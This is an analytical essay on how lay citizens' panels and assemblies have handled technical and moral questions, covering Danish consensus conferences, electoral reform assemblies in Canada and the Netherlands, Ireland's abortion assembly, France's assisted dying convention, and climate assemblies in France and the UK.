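Much of the argument concerned the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits for each year of delay. Damage of D in t years counts today as D / (1 + r)^t, where r is the rate. If pollution will do a million kroner's worth of damage in a century, it is worth spending only about 52,000 kroner now to prevent it at a rate of 3 per cent, about 370,000 at 1 per cent, and the full million at zero. Choosing r involves a forecast, because people in a century may be richer and better able to bear the loss, and a judgment about how much the interests of people not yet born should count. Somebody who sees only the final figure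 may not realise that an economist made that judgment.

The panel learned how far the economists disagreed with one another when the sociologist, who had experience with the surveys economists use to price nature, proposed setting the rate at zero. She knew this would wreck the method. The economists had to explain why they rejected her proposal and which rate they preferred. The panel then gave their disagreement a prominent place in its statement.

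The panel also complained that the surveys themselves put too much weight on people "as consumers rather than citizens". Economists ask people how much they would pay to keep, say, a wood, and treat the answers as a measure of the wood's value. These answers depend on how much money people have, but the same person might vote to protect a wood they could never afford to pay for and will never visit.

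An internationally recognised natural scientist also argued that economists tended to describe uncertainty as a shortage of data, when nobody has thought to look for some harms. One economist replied that a number was better than no number if politicians were to take the environment into account at all. Others blamed the uncertainty on gaps in the natural sciences. Neither reply seems to have satisfied the panel, which asked that analysts always state major uncertainties publicly and that politicians give weight to precaution.

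The panel's verdict, which Blok calls a "yes but", was that environmental economics is a useful practical tool on certain conditions. It wanted politicians, not economists, to set the goals and handle the ethical questions, and specialists from fields such as medicine and psychology to help design and check the analyses. Members also wanted economists to agree on a discount rate, because they feared that people with an interest in the result could otherwise manipulate it. An agreed rate would make that harder, but choosing one would still involve a value judgment. If ethical questions belong to politicians, as the panel said, politicians should have a say in the rate too.

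This is the best-documented case of a lay panel finding a value judgment inside a technical method. The members had help, and some of the sociologist's points reappeared almost word for word in their statement. Blok thinks the sociologist and the natural scientist were persuasive because they had mastered the technical details, whereas the experts on ethics were easier to dismiss as vague. The panel itself recognised which criticisms mattered and turned them into conditions. With different witnesses it might have missed the value judgment, and the witness list had gaps. No ecological economist appeared, although Denmark had at least one who was internationally known and criticised the standard approach from that neighbouring field.

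Blok thinks distrust of Lomborg's institute, whose reports one scientist attacked at the hearing, probably also contributed to the panel's scepticism. Afterwards the coordinator said that members had lost some respect for the economists because the economists were unable to listen, while some economists complained that the citizens would not listen to them. Blok sides largely with the citizens and admits that his account is not neutral. An economist could fairly ask whether the members understood why anyone discounts the future, and the record does not show whether they did.

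The parliamentary group responsible for environmental policy never discussed the statement. The coordinator called this lack of interest unusual, and Blok suggests that the government was already committed to environmental economics. So a lay panel may find the value judgment in an expert's method without anyone in power reconsidering it.

### Putting one question to several panels

The conclusions of a single panel of 15 could be due to a few forceful members or an unusually good witness. In March 1999, Denmark, Canada and Australia all held consensus conferences on food biotechnology. The Australian panel of 14 included a stockbroker, a furniture maker and a tarot reader. In *Publics at the technology table*, Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck (2001) compared the three conferences and concluded that the model works in different national and cultural settings.

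This answers the worry that lay panels could question experts only in Denmark, with its long tradition of adult education and public debate. It is weaker evidence that an informed public would reach one particular conclusion. Panels in this format write their own questions and choose from different lists of experts, so three conferences on the same topic do not repeat the same experiment. If their conclusions differ, the cause could be the country, the experts, the questions or chance.

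A closer comparison comes from within Denmark, where a later citizens' jury considered genetically modified plants. According to Participedia, its conditions were much like those of the 1999 panel. The jury said that developers should carefully examine the effects on groundwater, that plants for industrial use must not pollute more than conventional ones, and that products must carry labels. Its clearest message was that the public needed an open and nuanced debate. Both groups arrived at conditional acceptance, which is some reassurance that no single member had swayed the 1999 panel.

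The National Citizens' Technology Forum, held in the United States in March 2008, came closer to a proper repetition. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to improve people's abilities beyond treating illness. Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement* reports that 86 people formed six panels. They read background material, met face to face and took part in nine two-hour online sessions with scientists, and each panel then wrote its own report. The panels were in Arizona, California, Colorado, Georgia, New Hampshire and Wisconsin, so local opinion at one site could not explain a result that appeared at all six.

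The organisers also surveyed members before and after, which most consensus conferences do not do. Beforehand, 82 per cent were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of the technologies outweighed the risks, and afterwards 66 per cent still were, according to NC State University's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*. That is a change of about 14 people, if everyone answered both times. Greater caution seems a reasonable response, since most members were presumably hearing about the risks for the first time. But if the six panels shared a briefing that dwelt on risks, it would have moved them all in the same direction.

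Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, believe the exercise proved that consensus conferences can work across a large country and are compatible with American political norms. However, *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later chapter on the project, explains that recruiters told people they would produce recommendations for policy makers, although the project had no formal link to any.

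### The first American panel

Guston's study of an earlier American panel is unusual because it followed up the people involved. In April 1997, 15 residents of the Boston area met at Tufts University to discuss telecommunications and the future of democracy. The organisers rang about 1,000 randomly chosen phone numbers but found only nine panelists that way, and they recruited the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more diverse. Seven to nine months later, Guston's students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the panelists and most of the experts.

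Nine of the 14 panelists said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, and twelve said they had a different or better understanding of the technological issues facing the country. One had learned what a website cookie was and connected it with questions about privacy, the kind of link between fact and value that the method is meant to encourage. But the panelists reported these gains themselves, months later.

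One member of the steering committee concluded from the experts that there was no evidence that computers in schools improved learning, so wiring every classroom would waste money. The panel heard the same experts and still recommended the wiring. Guston points out that the panel's members may have missed the lack of evidence, distrusted the claim, or accepted it and applied a different value. They might, for instance, have thought that poor children should have the same access to computers as rich children, whatever the effect on their grades. Readers could have told which explanation was right if the report had given the panel's reasons for each recommendation.

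The experts did not obviously control the panel's conclusions. Seven of the 16 came from companies, more than from any other sector, yet the panel wanted telecommunications firms to spend part of their profits on widening access. One expert took this as a sign that lay people can resist business interests. A less charitable observer said that the panel "didn't come up with anything new". The experts were also not cross-examined together, because the organisers could not afford to keep them all there for the whole event. Sclove regretted this but thought the process had worked reasonably well anyway.

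All the interviewees who discussed policy agreed that the panel had not affected it. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and the panelists had chosen not to address the detailed regulations still under discussion. Their statement was too broad for officials to use. Panels that choose their own questions can ask about what matters to them, but their answers may not help with any decision the government still has to make.

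### Genome editing

More recent panels have considered genome editing, which changes DNA at chosen points. In Germany, a consumer panel wrote the *Consumer Vote "Genome Editing in the Field of Nutrition and Human Health"*, published by the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). The members called for public funding of research into both opportunities and risks, and wanted patent holders to supply methods that let others detect the use of editing. They also stated as fact that no method yet allowed safe editing directly in the human body, and that only treating cells outside the body worked.

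A claim like this can go out of date within a few years. Any recommendation about treating patients depends on it, though the panel's view that research should aim to improve life rather than make a profit does not. Governments that consult old reports therefore need to know which facts each conclusion rested on. The 1999 Danish report makes this fairly easy by setting out its assessments separately.

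A British citizens' jury on editing human embryos took a final vote on a question the organisers had set, and also made recommendations (Wellcome Connecting Science, 2023). A panel that votes on a set question has less freedom than a Danish panel, but its result addresses a decision that a government faces, and the vote count shows how many members disagreed.

### Why agreement may hide disagreement

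According to the introduction to the 1999 report, a Danish panel reports only what its members can agree on, so readers cannot tell what it left out. For example, they would not know whether any members wanted a ban on modified food but gave way on the last day.

*The Danish Consensus Conference (2026)*, a chapter evaluating the format, describes consensus as emerging from deliberation instead of from a vote or negotiation. Blok, however, thinks the 2003 statement most probably came from negotiation and compromise. There is no record of the closed sessions, so neither description can be checked, and members under time pressure may well have both deliberated and negotiated.

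The need to agree might also explain why so many panels accept a technology subject to stricter rules, clearer labels and more research, since both enthusiastic and worried members can support that. But a sensible person might reach the same conclusion about a promising technology with uncertain risks, so the pattern alone does not show that members were avoiding a decision. Some of their conditions were too specific to count as evasions. A five-year limit on patents and a compensation levy would have cost companies money, and the 1992 panel called one use of gene technology unacceptable and another ethical. A confidential vote on each recommendation before the final draft would show how much of the agreement was real, and would cost very little.

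Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, trace the expectation of agreement to Danish ideas about the common good, and find that governments elsewhere have adopted it for their own reasons. Officials often treat public unease about a technology as a problem and hope that dialogue will resolve it. They may be disappointed, since members of the 2008 American forum grew more worried. Horst and Irwin also cite scholars who ask why a consensus should be more useful to policy makers than a clear account of where people still disagree. The scholars have a point when the question is about values. If informed people remain divided over whether editing an embryo is acceptable, a government ought to know that, and a statement everyone could sign would hide the division.

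### The Board after 2011

The Board organised more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011. The government then decided to close it as a public body, and in 2012 parliament repealed the act that established it. A private non-profit foundation took over its name and work in June 2012, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of European technology assessment bodies. In 2023 the foundation merged with another Danish organisation, DeltagerDanmark, to form Democracy X.

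The new organisation is larger than the old one. In the early 2000s the Board had a secretariat of about 12 and an annual state subsidy of about 13 million kroner. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* announced a combined staff of 65. EPTA's *Denmark* notes that Democracy X still often works with members of parliament. But it has to earn its income from projects, so a future panel on a new technology will need a paying client.

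## How have citizens' assemblies handled electoral systems, abortion and assisted dying?

Unlike the Danish panels on gene technology, citizens' assemblies usually vote, so their records show how many members disagreed. Between 2004 and 2007, assemblies in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands each spent most of a year on the technical question of how an election should turn votes into seats. Choosing a system requires both factual knowledge of how each one works and a judgement about what elections are for.

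British Columbia used first past the post, in which each district has one seat and the candidate with the most votes wins it. In 1996 this system gave the New Democratic Party a majority of seats although the Liberals had won more votes. In 2001 the Liberals took 77 of the 79 seats with 58 per cent of the vote. Their government then asked an assembly of 160 citizens whether to change the system, and promised a referendum on any change the assembly proposed. According to the assembly's report, *Making Every Vote Count* (British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, 2004), staff sent 23,034 letters and 1,715 people replied that they were interested. A draw then picked one man and one woman from each district. No Aboriginal members were picked, so the organisers drew two Aboriginal members as well.

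Both Canadian assemblies ended up comparing first past the post with two alternatives. Under one of these, the single transferable vote (STV), each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. Candidates win a seat when they reach a quota, usually V / (S + 1) rounded down, plus one, where V is the number of votes and S the number of seats. With 100,000 votes and three seats, the quota is 25,001. A winner's votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If no remaining candidate reaches the quota, the last-placed candidate is eliminated and their votes are transferred in the same way, until all the seats are filled.

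Under the mixed member proportional system (MMP), people vote once for a local candidate and once for a party. Extra members from party lists then bring each party up to its share of the party vote. A party with 30 per cent of that vote in a 129-seat legislature is due about 39 seats, so if its candidates win 20 districts, it gets 19 more from its list.

### Learning how the systems work

Few members of British Columbia's citizens' assembly had heard of the electoral system they would eventually recommend, according to *Do citizens' assemblies make reasoned choices?* (Blais, Carty and Fournier, 2009). Over six weekends, two political scientists, Kenneth Carty and Campbell Sharman, gave lectures, and members discussed each one in small groups with a graduate student. Members also read a textbook on electoral systems and heard talks by its author and by an expert on New Zealand's recent switch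 to mixed-member proportional representation (MMP).

Ontario copied this plan for its 103 members and added practical exercises. Rose (2007), in *The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform*, describes mock elections in which members voted on the snacks for a later meeting. In a second round, staff varied features such as the number of seats per district so members could see the same kind of vote produce different winners.

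Rose also reports a four-question test in which members had to name countries that used particular kinds of system or ballot. At the start, 9 per cent of members got three or four right, and later 81 per cent did. Members clearly learned something, since open questions like these are hard to guess and few people would have picked up the answers from the news. But someone can remember that New Zealand uses MMP without knowing what a list member does. Rose was the assembly's academic director, so he was reporting on people he had helped to teach.

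The members' work on actual designs is better evidence of understanding. Lang (2007), in *But Is It for Real?*, followed the British Columbia assembly for eighteen months and interviewed about a third of its members. She found that members argued over the fine points of ballots and district sizes, and were irritated by campaigners at the public hearings who couldn't explain the systems they were promoting.

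### From three values to one system

When deliberation began in September 2004, the British Columbia members met in small groups to pick the three most important values for an electoral system and the least important one. The full assembly settled on local representation, proportionality (a party's share of seats should match its share of votes) and voter choice. Every group picked strong majority government as the least important.

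That ranking all but ruled out first past the post, which is defended mainly because it usually gives one party a majority. Lecturers had presented majority governments as stable. Some members replied that stability let a government impose its will between elections, when voters had no say. Lang considers this a substantive argument, although some discussion leaders dismissed it as semantic. She also noticed that members hardly mentioned courts or opposition parties, which are supposed to restrain a government between elections. Members could state the value behind their judgment, but they may have relied on an incomplete picture of the facts.

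Both STV and MMP satisfied the three values to some degree, so the members tried to build a detailed version of each. STV required about five decisions, and they finished it in a weekend. MMP required fifteen or sixteen, and each choice affected the others. Members could not agree whom a list politician would represent, and they left the design incomplete. On 23 October they chose STV by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping first past the post and 146 to 7 in favour of recommending STV to the public.

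Their reasoning makes sense given what they meant by local representation. Many of them thought politicians represented their party to the district when they should represent the district to their party. Under STV, candidates from the same party compete for votes, so each has a reason to look after the district. But STV probably also benefited from a staff ruling that the legislature had to stay at 79 seats, which the written mandate did not plainly require. Every list seat under MMP would then have replaced a local one, enlarging the remaining districts in a province where two already covered more than 160,000 square kilometres each. Several members later told Lang they thought the ruling had tilted the choice towards STV. It would have had to sway 47 people to change the result, which is a large number, though the unfinished MMP design may have swayed some too.

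The outvoted members mostly accepted the decision. *When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Patrick Fournier and colleagues, compared all three assemblies and found that over 80 per cent of those on the losing side were satisfied with their assembly's decision, as quoted in *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly* by Blais, Daoust and colleagues. People who have spent a year together may be reluctant to complain, so Blais, Daoust and colleagues looked at a weekend assembly of about 100 people in Longueuil, Quebec, in 2023, which voted on four changes to local elections. Only two participants were dissatisfied with how it had gone, and four of the seven who lost three votes were very satisfied. Losers evidently thought the process was fair, which counts against heavy-handed steering, but they might not have noticed subtler steering.

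### Why Ontario and the Netherlands chose differently

The Ontario Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform wanted much the same things as British Columbia's assembly. In its newsletter, *The Ballot* (2007), the chair listed strong local representation, more voter choice and proportional results. But when members voted on the alternatives, 78 backed mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) and only eight backed the single transferable vote (STV), according to a *Toronto Star* report cited in FairVote's *Fear, fact and fiction*. In April 2007, 16 of the 103 members preferred to keep first past the post.

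*When Citizens Decide* attributes the contrast to the two groups valuing different objectives. That may be right, but their short lists of values are almost identical, so the difference would have to lie in how they weighed or understood the objectives. The practical constraints also differed. Ontario's members proposed a legislature of 129 seats, about 90 of them local, when the province had 103 districts. This let them add list members while giving up only about 13 local seats, which British Columbia's seat limit would not have allowed.

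The Netherlands already had a proportional system, so its assembly of 140 citizens had little reason to consider either Canadian proposal as a way to correct lopsided results. It concentrated on how much say voters have over individual candidates. FairVote's *Electoral Reform in the Netherlands* reports that the last vote was between a new formula for allocating seats and a more open party list, which would let voters influence which of a party's candidates took its seats. Members chose the open list and called their advice *Met één stem meer keus*, or "more choice with one vote".

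The three assemblies could all have been right, because voters in different places can reasonably want different things from an election, and a reform that fixes one system may be pointless in another. But their answers don't show that the method is reliable. The theory behind mini-publics implies that a second assembly in British Columbia, drawn and taught in the same way, would also have chosen STV. French (2012) doubts this in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, and nobody has tested it. Chance in the selection of members is unlikely to explain a vote as lopsided as 123 to 31. However, the members influenced one another for months, so a group with different persuasive speakers might have united just as strongly behind MMP.

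The closest thing to a repeated result is that both Canadian assemblies rejected first past the post by large majorities, but this may be because of who volunteered. About 6 per cent of invited voters accepted, and Rose concedes that people with no interest in changing the system may have thrown the letter away. A few opponents of reform did take part in Ontario and said so during the lectures, but people who are content with how elections work have less reason than critics to spend a year of weekends studying them.

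### What voters did with the proposals

British Columbia held its referendum in May 2005. STV won 57.3 per cent of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent. It put the proposal to voters again in 2009, and support fell to 39 per cent. Ontario's voters rejected MMP in October 2007, with 37 per cent in favour.

Many voters had barely heard of the proposals. In two polls shortly before the 2005 vote, two-thirds of respondents knew little or nothing about the referendum. Fournier and colleagues blame the defeats largely on this lack of information. Voters who knew more about the assemblies and about electoral reform were more favourable, and in a simulation that gave everyone the opinions of the informed minority, the proposals did much better. French objects that the cause may run the other way, because people who already disliked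 the old system had more reason to read about a new one. The simulation can't rule this out, but researchers could test it by giving the information to randomly chosen voters.

Support for STV fell by 18 points between the 2005 and 2009 referendums, although voters were considering the same basic system, recommended by the same assembly. This makes it hard to treat a referendum as a verdict on an assembly's judgment. In 2005 voters still had two strange elections fresh in their minds, and French suspects that these memories raised support for STV more than the assembly's reputation did.

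He also questions whether members were still typical citizens by the end. Most speakers at the hearings in British Columbia wanted MMP, but the members chose STV, confident that they now understood the subject better than the speakers did. The members were probably right, and the speakers were not a random sample of the public. But after a year of study, the 160 members had become a new kind of expert, and a voter who trusts their recommendation because they are "people like me" overlooks how much they had changed.

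### Abortion in Ireland

Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 considered abortion, a subject on which almost everyone already held a view. In 1983 voters had added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, giving a foetus a right to life equal to that of the pregnant woman. The amendment made abortion illegal in nearly all cases, and only another referendum could remove it. The government asked 99 citizens and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, to consider the amendment. The same assembly later discussed other subjects, including climate policy.

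Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Doctors explained the medical risks and how foetal abnormalities are diagnosed, and lawyers explained what different constitutional wordings would allow. Members also heard ethicists disagree with one another, advocacy groups on both sides make their cases, and recordings of six women describing how the Eighth Amendment had affected them.

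The assembly then divided the decision into a series of ballots. In the first, 87 per cent of members voted against keeping the amendment unchanged. In the second, 56 per cent voted to replace or amend the text rather than delete it. In the third, 57 per cent wanted the new text to leave the rules on abortion to parliament. Finally, members voted separately on each reason for which abortion might be lawful, and on how late in pregnancy it should be allowed. Support was 89 per cent for cases of rape, 72 per cent for social and economic reasons, and 64 per cent for abortion without restriction as to reason.

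This sequence let members who accepted abortion after rape but not on request vote for that position, whereas a single vote for or against abortion would have made them choose between two positions they did not hold. It also separated the legal question of whether the constitution or parliament should set the rules from the moral question. The order of the ballots still mattered, because members who wanted the amendment deleted outright had already lost by the third ballot and had to choose between two kinds of replacement.

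A parliamentary committee reviewed the assembly's work, and in May 2018 the government asked voters to replace the amendment with a clause allowing parliament to legislate. They agreed by 66.4 per cent to 33.6. Later that year parliament legalised abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, and on limited grounds after that.

In the referendum, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the amendment. The closest ballot in the assembly was the first, in which 87 per cent of members wanted change. On that comparison, support for change was much higher among members than among the public. Supporters of assemblies often compare the referendum result with the 64 per cent of members who favoured abortion without restriction as to reason, but voters were answering a different question. Neither comparison is exact, because voters also knew by the time of the referendum that the government planned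 to allow abortion up to 12 weeks.

Even a perfect match between the figures would suggest only that the assembly resembled the electorate, not that either had judged well. Two-thirds of voters approved the Eighth Amendment in 1983, so if a majority vote proved a moral judgment correct, Irish voters would have been right both to adopt it and to repeal it. It is also unclear how the match would show good deliberation. Most voters had not studied the matter for five weekends, so if members ended up where the public already was, the weekends may not have changed the conclusion. They may instead have produced a proposal detailed enough for politicians to act on, after decades of avoiding the subject. Such a proposal is politically useful, but it does not test the quality of the members' reasoning.

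### Assisted dying in France

In December 2022 the French government convened 184 citizens, chosen by lot, to consider whether the rules on end-of-life care suited the situations people faced. They met for 27 days, finishing in April 2023. French law already let doctors sedate dying patients until death in some circumstances, but they could not give a patient a lethal drug. Members heard from medical staff, philosophers, religious leaders and people from countries with different laws.

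About three-quarters of the members supported some form of assisted dying, and nearly all wanted better palliative care, which relieves suffering without trying to cure the illness. Some supporters of assisted dying wanted to allow only assisted suicide, in which patients take the drug themselves, while others would also allow euthanasia, in which a doctor gives it. The convention's report set out these positions along with the arguments of the quarter who opposed assisted dying.

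Legislation followed slowly. The government introduced a bill in April 2024, but it lapsed that June when President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the National Assembly, the lower house of parliament. Members of parliament later split the subject into two bills. On 27 May 2025 the National Assembly approved the palliative care bill without opposition and the assisted dying bill by 305 votes to 199, and both went to the Senate. The assisted dying bill required patients to take the drug themselves unless they were physically unable to. So elected politicians settled the point on which the citizens had disagreed, and chose a more restrictive rule than many of the citizens wanted.

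### Why these questions were manageable

Lay members coped with difficult moral questions about abortion and assisted dying and with technical ones about electoral systems, partly because each question was reduced to a handful of options. Organisers did some of this narrowing. Irish members voted on a set list of reasons for abortion, and staff in British Columbia sorted the world's electoral systems into five families before members compared them. Narrowing a question makes it easier to answer, but it also gives influence to whoever narrows it.

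Members could also picture the consequences of their choice. Other places had already tried almost every option, so much of what members needed to know was on record. Ireland has used STV for about a century, New Zealand had recently adopted MMP, and several of France's neighbours allow assisted dying. Members still relied on some forecasts. The British Columbia assembly expected STV to make campaigns less hostile, because a candidate who insults a rival loses the second preferences of that rival's supporters. Researchers can look for that effect in Irish or Australian elections without waiting for British Columbia to adopt STV.

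Members also heard from witnesses who had lived with the problem. When members are deciding whether a law is cruel, an account from a woman who had to travel abroad for an abortion gives them evidence that statistics cannot. But such evidence covers only the people who can give it. An opponent of abortion would say that the foetus has the most at stake and cannot testify, and people who have had an assisted death cannot report any regret.

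Members of the electoral reform assemblies had direct experience of the issue, having voted in the elections that had gone wrong. No working politician attended the learning or deliberation weekends in British Columbia, and Lang thinks this may have hardened members' hostility to parties. Ontario's members spent 90 minutes questioning three former politicians about their work. They later chose a system in which parties control the order of the lists, while British Columbia's members chose one that many politicians saw as an attack on parties. One session is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it suggests that members should hear from the people they are inclined to blame.

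### When voters say no

The 2018 referendum made Ireland the standard example of a successful assembly, but a later Irish assembly gives reason for caution. In 2020 and 2021, 99 citizens and a chair considered gender equality, including a passage in the 1937 constitution about the support a woman gives the state by her "life within the home". They recommended replacing the passage with a gender-neutral clause obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. They also wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage.

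In March 2024 voters rejected two amendments that the government had put to a referendum, with nearly 68 per cent against the one on families and nearly 74 per cent against the one on care. The government had changed the assembly's proposal on care a good deal. Its clause covered only care between family members, not care in the wider community, and said that the state would "strive to support" it. Some carers and disability campaigners opposed the clause because it promised too little. The amendment on families was closer to what the assembly had asked for, but it relied on the phrase "durable relationships", which the government did not define and opponents attacked as vague.

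The family result is therefore some evidence that the assembly misjudged what the public would accept, or that voters disliked the wording. The care result is weaker evidence about the assembly, because someone who wanted exactly what it had recommended could reasonably have voted no.

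## What happened when assemblies took on climate policy?

Climate policy is harder to break up than abortion, which Irish members could vote on one reason at a time, or electoral reform, where British Columbia's choice came down to a few systems. A government that wants to cut emissions needs hundreds of measures in heating, transport, farming and industry, and these usually have to add up to a numerical target. Many of the effects will take decades to arrive, and no country has finished making the cuts, so members cannot look abroad for results as they could with STV or assisted dying.

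The measures also affect one another. Suppose insulation would cut the heat a house needs by 40 per cent, and a heat pump would cut the emissions from each unit of heat by 75 per cent. Adding the two savings gives 115 per cent, which is impossible. With both measures, the house emits 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 per cent, of its original emissions, a saving of 85 per cent. A person can have sensible views on insulation and heat pumps without being able to tell whether a package of 150 such measures meets a target.

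### The French convention and its target

In November 2018, a planned rise in France's carbon tax on fuels helped set off the Gilets Jaunes (yellow vests) protests. The protesters thought it unfair to charge ordinary drivers more while cutting taxes for the rich. President Emmanuel Macron responded by creating a Citizens' Convention for Climate and promised to pass its proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or into regulations. *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) reports the findings of 30 researchers who observed the meetings and surveyed the members.

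The French government asked 150 citizens how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". They met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, with two more online, at a cost of €6.7 million. The organisers assigned members at random to five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. Each group questioned experts and drafted measures, and a committee of lawyers turned many of the drafts into legal text. The five topics covered how people use energy but largely left out how France should produce it, including the future of nuclear power.

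In the final session members voted on 44 blocks of measures and approved 43, which contained 149 proposals. They rejected a 28-hour working week, which many called unrealistic, and only 60 per cent supported lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h. Every other block got at least 85 per cent. These majorities are weak evidence of support for individual measures, because a member who disliked one measure could reject it only by rejecting its whole block. Each member had also helped to draft only about a fifth of the measures. When the researchers asked members how far they trusted the other groups' work, the average answer was 7.8 out of 10. Trusting colleagues was a reasonable way to deal with 149 proposals, but it meant that most votes for a measure came from people who had not studied it closely.

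Nobody checked before the vote whether the measures together would meet the 40 per cent target. The convention's final report, Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020), gives each objective one to three stars for its effect on emissions and marks some as impossible to assess. A few members of the technical advisory group awarded the stars, and the citizens saw them only days before voting. The stars cannot be added up to estimate the total effect, and because the advisers worked topic by topic, three stars for a food measure may represent a much smaller saving than three stars for a transport measure.

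Giraudet and colleagues suggest that the convention may have lacked the resources for a full calculation. That only partly excuses it, since the government produced one for its own climate bill within months. The government estimated that the bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, and France's High Council on Climate thought the figure was lower. The bill was a reworked version of the proposals, so we can't tell from these estimates what the original 149 would have achieved. *La Convention citoyenne sur le climat*, an article from the sustainable development institute IDDRI, nevertheless concludes that informed citizens can produce proposals equal to the challenge. IDDRI's director sat on the advisory group, and the claim is hard to support without a calculation for the original proposals.

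Macron accepted 146 of the proposals and turned down the speed limit, a 4 per cent tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. At an extra session in February 2021, members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average, though about 20 of them seem to have given zeros as a protest. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) cites Averchenkova's (2024) finding that the government had implemented 20 per cent of the measures in full, 51 per cent partly or in altered form, and 22 per cent not at all.

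### Who should pay a carbon tax?

The convention existed because of the carbon tax, and the organisers planned to have members discuss it. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. By the second, many found a rise acceptable if the money went towards cutting emissions. Then a few members angrily interrupted a session where economists were setting out the arguments for and against. They said they were not there to make up for the government's failures. One pointed to a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden agenda, and the researchers later admitted that some of their questions could seem biased. The convention never returned to the subject. At the end, 57 per cent of the 105 members who voted supported waiting five years before discussing any increase, and 28 per cent opposed the delay.

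Giraudet and colleagues take the episode as evidence that members could overrule the organisers. It was also a poor way to reach a judgment, because a handful of people cut the hearing short before everyone else had weighed the arguments. Losing the carbon tax mattered more than losing one measure among many, because the tax could have provided some of the coordination that five separate groups could not. A carbon tax puts the same price on a tonne of carbon dioxide wherever it comes from, so it encourages people to make the cheapest cuts first, whatever the sector.

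Still, the members seem to have objected to who would pay, not to taxing carbon itself. In their report, they justified the delay by saying that households first need the means to change their habits. In the same consultation, over 89 per cent of participants wanted to end tax exemptions for fossil fuels such as aviation kerosene. The report also lists an extra carbon tax on large industrial sites among its financing ideas.

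Ireland's assembly reached a more favourable view of carbon taxes in 2017, after only two weekends on climate change. A large majority of its members said they were willing to pay more tax on activities that emit a lot of carbon, provided the government spent the money on climate measures and protected the poorest households. They voted on the principle and these conditions, but did not vote on a tax rate. Many French members might have accepted the same conditions, but nobody asked them after the outburst.

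### Dividing the members in the UK

Climate Assembly UK had about a tenth of the French assembly's budget. Six committees of the House of Commons asked its 108 members how the country should reach net zero by 2050, meaning that it would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The members met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic.

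To fit everything in, the organisers split members at random into three groups for most of the second weekend and all of the third. One group discussed travel, another the home, and the third both shopping and farming. On some recommendations, only the group that had studied the subject voted. An organiser explained that people who had not heard the evidence could not cast an informed vote. The French assembly had let all its members vote on everything. When an assembly divides its members, either most of the voters have not studied the measure or only a few people vote on it.

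Elstub and colleagues (2021), in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, studied the results through surveys, interviews and observation. They conclude that such a wide remit reduced what members learned, left their recommendations uncoordinated and weakened the effect on government. The weaker effect on government has the clearest support. Civil servants who briefed ministers said it was hard to give much weight to a vote by 36 or 37 people, and one imagined a minister dismissing a measure because only 17 out of 30 had backed it. That objection would be reasonable, because if the informed public were evenly split, a random group of 30 would produce at least 17 votes in favour about three times in ten.

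There is also convincing evidence that the groups were poorly coordinated. Members of the travel group made their choices without knowing what the shopping group was deciding, even though more online ordering puts more vans on the road. The committees had told the organisers to drop certain topics if time ran short, including freight transport, which connects the two subjects. Some members asked why nobody had covered it.

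The case on learning is weaker. Members rated how far they agreed that they had learned a lot, from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree". The average went from 1.47 after the first weekend to 1.64 after the third, a statistically significant fall in agreement. But most members still thought they were learning a great deal, and newcomers to any subject tend to learn most at the start. The interviews are more worrying. One member felt that "a lot of people were ending the day very confused", and others said they had not had time to digest the first two weekends before the third began.

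Members' sense of influence fell much further, from 2.12 after the first weekend to 3.01 after the third, on a similar scale where higher scores mean less influence. This may be because experts had written the options. In the third weekend, the group on shopping had to consider three possible futures that put different weight on efficiency, on repairing and sharing, and on using less. One member refused to take part in the first vote because "I didn't own what was being asked of me". Dividing members into topic groups seems a less likely cause, since one voice counts for more among 36 people than among 108, and the score was still 2.90 during the online weekends, after the topic groups had finished.

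Elstub and colleagues recommend that whoever commissions an assembly set only a broad subject and let members narrow it after some initial learning. Members would then probably have more time for each topic and be more committed to the result. But the sectors they left out would still produce emissions, so someone else would have to find cuts there and check that they fitted with the assembly's proposals. More money is also only a partial solution, because the French organisers had far more and still split their members up by topic.

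### Citizens' recommendations and national plans

Members were willing to recommend bold measures despite the wide remit. Lage, Thema and colleagues (2023) compared what climate assemblies recommended with what governments were planning in *Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation*. They focused on "sufficiency", which means reducing how much people consume and produce by changing how they live. For example, a sufficiency policy aims to get people to drive less, rather than to make cars more efficient or run them on wind power.

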